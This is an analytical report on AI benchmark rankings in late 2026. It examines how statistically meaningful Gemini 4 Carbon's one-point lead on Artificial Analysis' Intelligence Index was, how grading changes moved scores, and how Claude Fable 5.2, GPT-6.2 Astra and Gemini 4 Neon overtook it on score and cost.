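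Pairing doesn't reduce the error from reruns, because luck in one model's attempts is independent of luck in the other's. With a standard error of about 0.6 for each model, the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.8. If Carbon's measured lead was exactly one point and Artificial Analysis ran all the tests again, Opus 5.5 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of coming out ahead. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, makes the general point that two scores from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

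A one-point lead is still some evidence that Carbon is the stronger model. If the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points and we know nothing else about the models, there is about an 80% chance that Carbon would lead on a very large set of similar tasks weighted the same way. The gap would have to be about 2.4 points to meet the usual 95% standard. Carbon's leads of nine points over Argon and four points over GPT-6.1 Sol easily meet it, but its two-point lead over GPT-6 Astra falls a little short.

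### Margins of error and the number of models

Neither the announcement of version 5 nor Artificial Analysis' article on Carbon gives a margin of error for the index. The reported margin for version 4 was ±1 point. If that was a 95% interval for repeated runs, the standard error was about 0.5 points, close to the 0.6 estimated above for version 5. The difference between two scores with that margin would have a margin of about ±1.4 points, which is larger than Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5.

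A margin of error for comparing two models is also too narrow for ranking many. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and proposes one statistical model for all the pairs instead of a separate test for each. The index chart on Artificial Analysis' model pages shows 27 models by default, or 351 pairs. If all 27 were equally good, separate tests at the 95% standard would still produce about 18 false findings of a significant difference.

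When several models score close together, the highest score is more likely than the others to have been raised by chance, so it tends to overstate the model's ability. On 28 October, three models were within two points of each other.

### Changes in grading

Standard errors don't account for grading mistakes, which can be just as large. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of the index, a minor update that replaced the grader models on several tests and brought in a newer version of a banking test. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 61 on version 4.1 to 63, an increase twice the size of Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5, although the model had not changed.

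Such changes affect rankings less than scores, because a stricter or more lenient grader tends to move all models' scores in the same direction. Artificial Analysis reported that the order of the models stayed largely the same in August. On AA-Briefcase, it also always uses the same judge model for a given content check, whichever model wrote the document.

Carbon's score also changed in November, when Artificial Analysis adopted a more robust grading method for the physics test CritPt, regraded every model and called the result version 5.0.1. Carbon rose to about 60. Opus 5.5 rose to 59, according to a later table from Google DeepMind, so the gap was still one point, at least after rounding. This is mildly reassuring, but the regrade covered only 10% of the index and included no new attempts at the tasks.

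### Other rankings

The Vals Index, from the testing company Vals AI, also ranked Carbon above Opus 5.5, but the agreement means little because Carbon led by only 0.2 percentage points in Google DeepMind's launch table. Google's later table gives Opus 5.5 70.1% on version 2.2 of the Vals Index, which differs from its score in the launch table by 0.1 points, half of Carbon's lead. The Coding Agent Index ranked Opus 5.5 above Carbon.

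The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks, using a statistical model to estimate how difficult each one is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Nobody sets the weights by hand, which avoids some of the arguments about how much hallucination should count, but the choice of benchmarks still matters. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks scored with Elo ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so a test like AA-Briefcase, Carbon's weakest, would not count if scored that way.

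A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an Epoch score. Epoch accepts results that developers report themselves, so a model can qualify even if outsiders don't have access to it. Epoch warns that developers may select the results that make their models look good, and it tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Epoch also publishes an uncertainty range for each score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range covers about a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are fixed at 130 and 150 on the scale. With ranges that wide, Epoch's index could show that Carbon and Opus 5.5 were both among the leading models, but it would be unlikely to show which was better.

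## How the lead was overtaken in November

Carbon held first place for 12 or 13 days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Franzen reported the next morning that it had taken the lead on the Intelligence Index. By 18 November two more models had passed Carbon, one of them from Google.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 at 65 at max effort. Carbon had 60 by then, after a small rescoring. The five-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, unlike Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5, which could have been due to chance.

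Artificial Analysis wrote articles about Carbon and the two models that came after Fable 5.2, but apparently not about Fable 5.2 itself. Its comparisons with other models give a partial picture. In mid-November Fable 5.2 was first on HLE-Diamond and the hard subset of CritPt. Of these two, Carbon had previously led only HLE-Diamond. Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. According to Franzen, Carbon still led Zapier's benchmark of work across business applications.

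Fable 5.2 scored 65 with a fallback, which passes some requests to a different model. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, older Opus models answered the requests that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, and produced about 4% of the output (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share for Fable 5.2 may differ.

Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on version 4.1.1 of the index at the start of September, then the highest score Artificial Analysis had measured. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, so its lower score is not evidence of a decline.

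Fable 5.2, the new leader, cost an average of $26.54 per index task, about 3.4 times as much as Carbon at standard prices and 2.6 times as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 had cost half as much, $13.04 per task. Anthropic had lowered the list price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Fable 5.2 probably used many more tokens than Fable 5.1.

Running the whole index took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The output cost $11,000. The input cost between about $4,500 and $226,000, depending on how much of it came from the cache, because Anthropic discounts cached input by 98%.

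LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reported that the model made sense only at high effort and was less effective at medium and low. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more positive in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) but also thought most people would notice little difference. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or long tasks and expects it to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most other purposes. The two models are six points apart on the index. This gap is compatible with Mowshowitz's view because the index consists largely of hard and long tasks.

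### Carbon's general release

Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, a day after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Most of Google's customers therefore could not use Carbon while it was in first place.

Consumers got access through AI Ultra, Google's most expensive subscription, which starts at about $100 a month in the United States. Subscribers could use the model in the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search, and the coding product Antigravity (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). In AI Mode, Google limited the model to adults with personal accounts in supported countries and capped daily use.

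Developers and businesses could pay by the token instead. Google's separate cybersecurity version, which had fewer guardrails, remained restricted to members of the Fairwind Program.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place a week later. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports that it gained five points on GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that earlier model at 57, so GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, two points more than Carbon.

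GPT-6.2 Astra took first place from Carbon on Terminal-Bench-Science. It also came second to Fable 5.2 on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience accuracy. The science tests and HLE-Diamond make up 35% of the index, so gains there have a large effect on the overall score.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with Carbon's 11%, which gave Carbon a 2.4-point advantage on the index. Astra still finished two points ahead overall, so it must have led by about 4.4 points on the rest of the index.

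GPT-6.2 Astra's higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience probably didn't make up for its wrong answers. Carbon gets about 10.3 index points from that test. With a 59% hallucination rate, Astra would need an accuracy of about 82% to get as many, and the highest accuracy in October was 68%. Someone who chose Carbon because it rarely guesses would have had little reason to switch.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better coding and fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis' results support the claim about tokens more than the one about coding. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as its predecessor, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis traced Sol's decline to SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, a test of answering questions about code, where the new model left out key facts more often.

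But Sol was the more serious competitor on price. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and three points below Carbon. It cost roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of Astra's cost and about an eighth of Carbon's standard cost.

Artificial Analysis also plots scores against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on score or cost without doing worse on the other. On 17 November every model on the frontier came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Carbon, a Google model, was not on it, so another model, or Carbon itself at a different effort level, scored at least as high for no more money.

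### Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis gave it 61, one point more than Carbon and enough for third place.

Neon scored one point higher than Carbon at xhigh, an effort level that Carbon did not have and that Google had introduced shortly before with another model, Hydrogen. At high effort, the level at which Artificial Analysis tested Carbon, Neon only matched Carbon's score. Neon's clearer improvement was in cost and speed.

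| | Carbon (high) | Neon (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 60 | 61 |
| Cost per task, standard prices | $7.76 | $6.44 |
| Time per task | about 36 minutes | about 21 minutes |
| Output tokens per second | about 57 | about 110 |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $4 / $20 | $3 / $15 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,609 | 1,700 |
| GDP.pdf | 28.4% | 28.0% |

Neon used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon and was cheaper only because Google charged 25% less per token.

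Artificial Analysis credits Neon with small improvements in office work, visual reasoning and coding. Office work accounts for most of the increase in its score. Neon gained 91 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, Carbon's weakest test, which adds about 0.7 index points. Neon also had the highest presentation rating of any model, 1,771, up from Carbon's 1,598. Its overall rating of 1,700 was still well below Claude Sonnet 5.5's October rating of 1,812.

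The score of 61 does not reflect the improvement in visual reasoning, because Neon beat Carbon on GDP.pdf only at high effort. Google measured a two-point gain on its own test of office work with complex visual files, which is not part of the index.

Neon also scored 59 on the Coding Agent Index in Google's coding product, one point above both Opus 5.5 at max and Fable 5.2 at xhigh in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis described Neon as "in line with" the two Claude models. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

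### Why the scores of Carbon and Opus 5.5 changed

Between late October and 18 November, the scores of both models rose on one Artificial Analysis index and fell on the other.

| | Carbon, 28 October | Carbon, mid-November | Opus 5.5, 28 October | Opus 5.5, mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 59 | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 55 | 62 | 58 |

The rise on the Intelligence Index came from the CritPt regrade, the only change listed after version 5.0 in Artificial Analysis's published version history.

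The regrading may have changed only a few results. A model makes 200 attempts on CritPt, so each attempt newly marked correct adds 0.05 index points. A full point would take 20 such corrections, but if Carbon's unrounded score had been 59.4, two would have raised its rounded score from 59 to 60. GPT-6 Astra stayed at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, which also suggests that the changes were small.

Artificial Analysis has not explained the drop on the Coding Agent Index. Its version history covers only the Intelligence Index, and the article on Neon gives the new coding scores without comment. Both models lost four points, so a change to the tests or the grading is more likely than a change in either model.

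One possibility is a harder version of FrontierCode. When Carbon came out, the Coding Agent Index still used FrontierCode 1.1, on which Carbon scored 51% and Opus 5.5 scored 56%. The Intelligence Index already used version 2.0, where Opus 5.5 had 46% and Carbon probably had about 40%. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) names three tests in the Coding Agent Index: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. If these are the only ones and count equally, switching to FrontierCode 2.0 would have changed the scores by

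Carbon: (40 − 51) / 3 = −3.7 points

Opus 5.5: (46 − 56) / 3 = −3.3 points.

After rounding, either could appear as a drop of four. The match is good, but it depends on an estimate for Carbon and results from a different harness, so it is only a plausible guess.

Whatever the cause, the October and November coding scores are not comparable. Carbon and Neon each scored 59 at launch, but on the November scale Neon was about three points ahead.

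### The end of the discount

Customers who got access to Carbon through the general release had only three weeks at half price, because the launch discount was due to end on 30 November.

Franzen compared list prices, at which Carbon cost a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2 during the discount and half as much afterward. Franzen also warned that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to run on some tasks. On the index, however, Carbon's cost advantage was larger than the list prices suggest. An average task cost 29% as much with Carbon as with Fable 5.2 at standard prices, and about 15% as much at the discounted price.

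At high effort, Neon matched Carbon's score for less than $3.88 per task, half of Carbon's standard cost. Carbon cost about $3.88 with its half-price discount, so Neon was already slightly cheaper, even though Neon's tokens cost 50% more at the time. From 1 December, at its standard price, Carbon would cost more than twice as much per task as Neon.

Neon was also easier to get, because Google made it available to developers at launch and included it in the cheaper Pro subscription as well as Ultra. Carbon still appealed to people who had found it better for their particular work, or who valued its low hallucination rate and had no comparable figure for Neon.

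### The top of the index after Neon

The latest full set of scores dates from mid-November, and Artificial Analysis had announced no new leader by 25 November. Counting each model once, at its best effort level, the order was:

| Rank | Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 62 | – |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 |
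| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | $10.04 |

Carbon had fallen to fourth place and Opus 5.5 to fifth, still one point apart.
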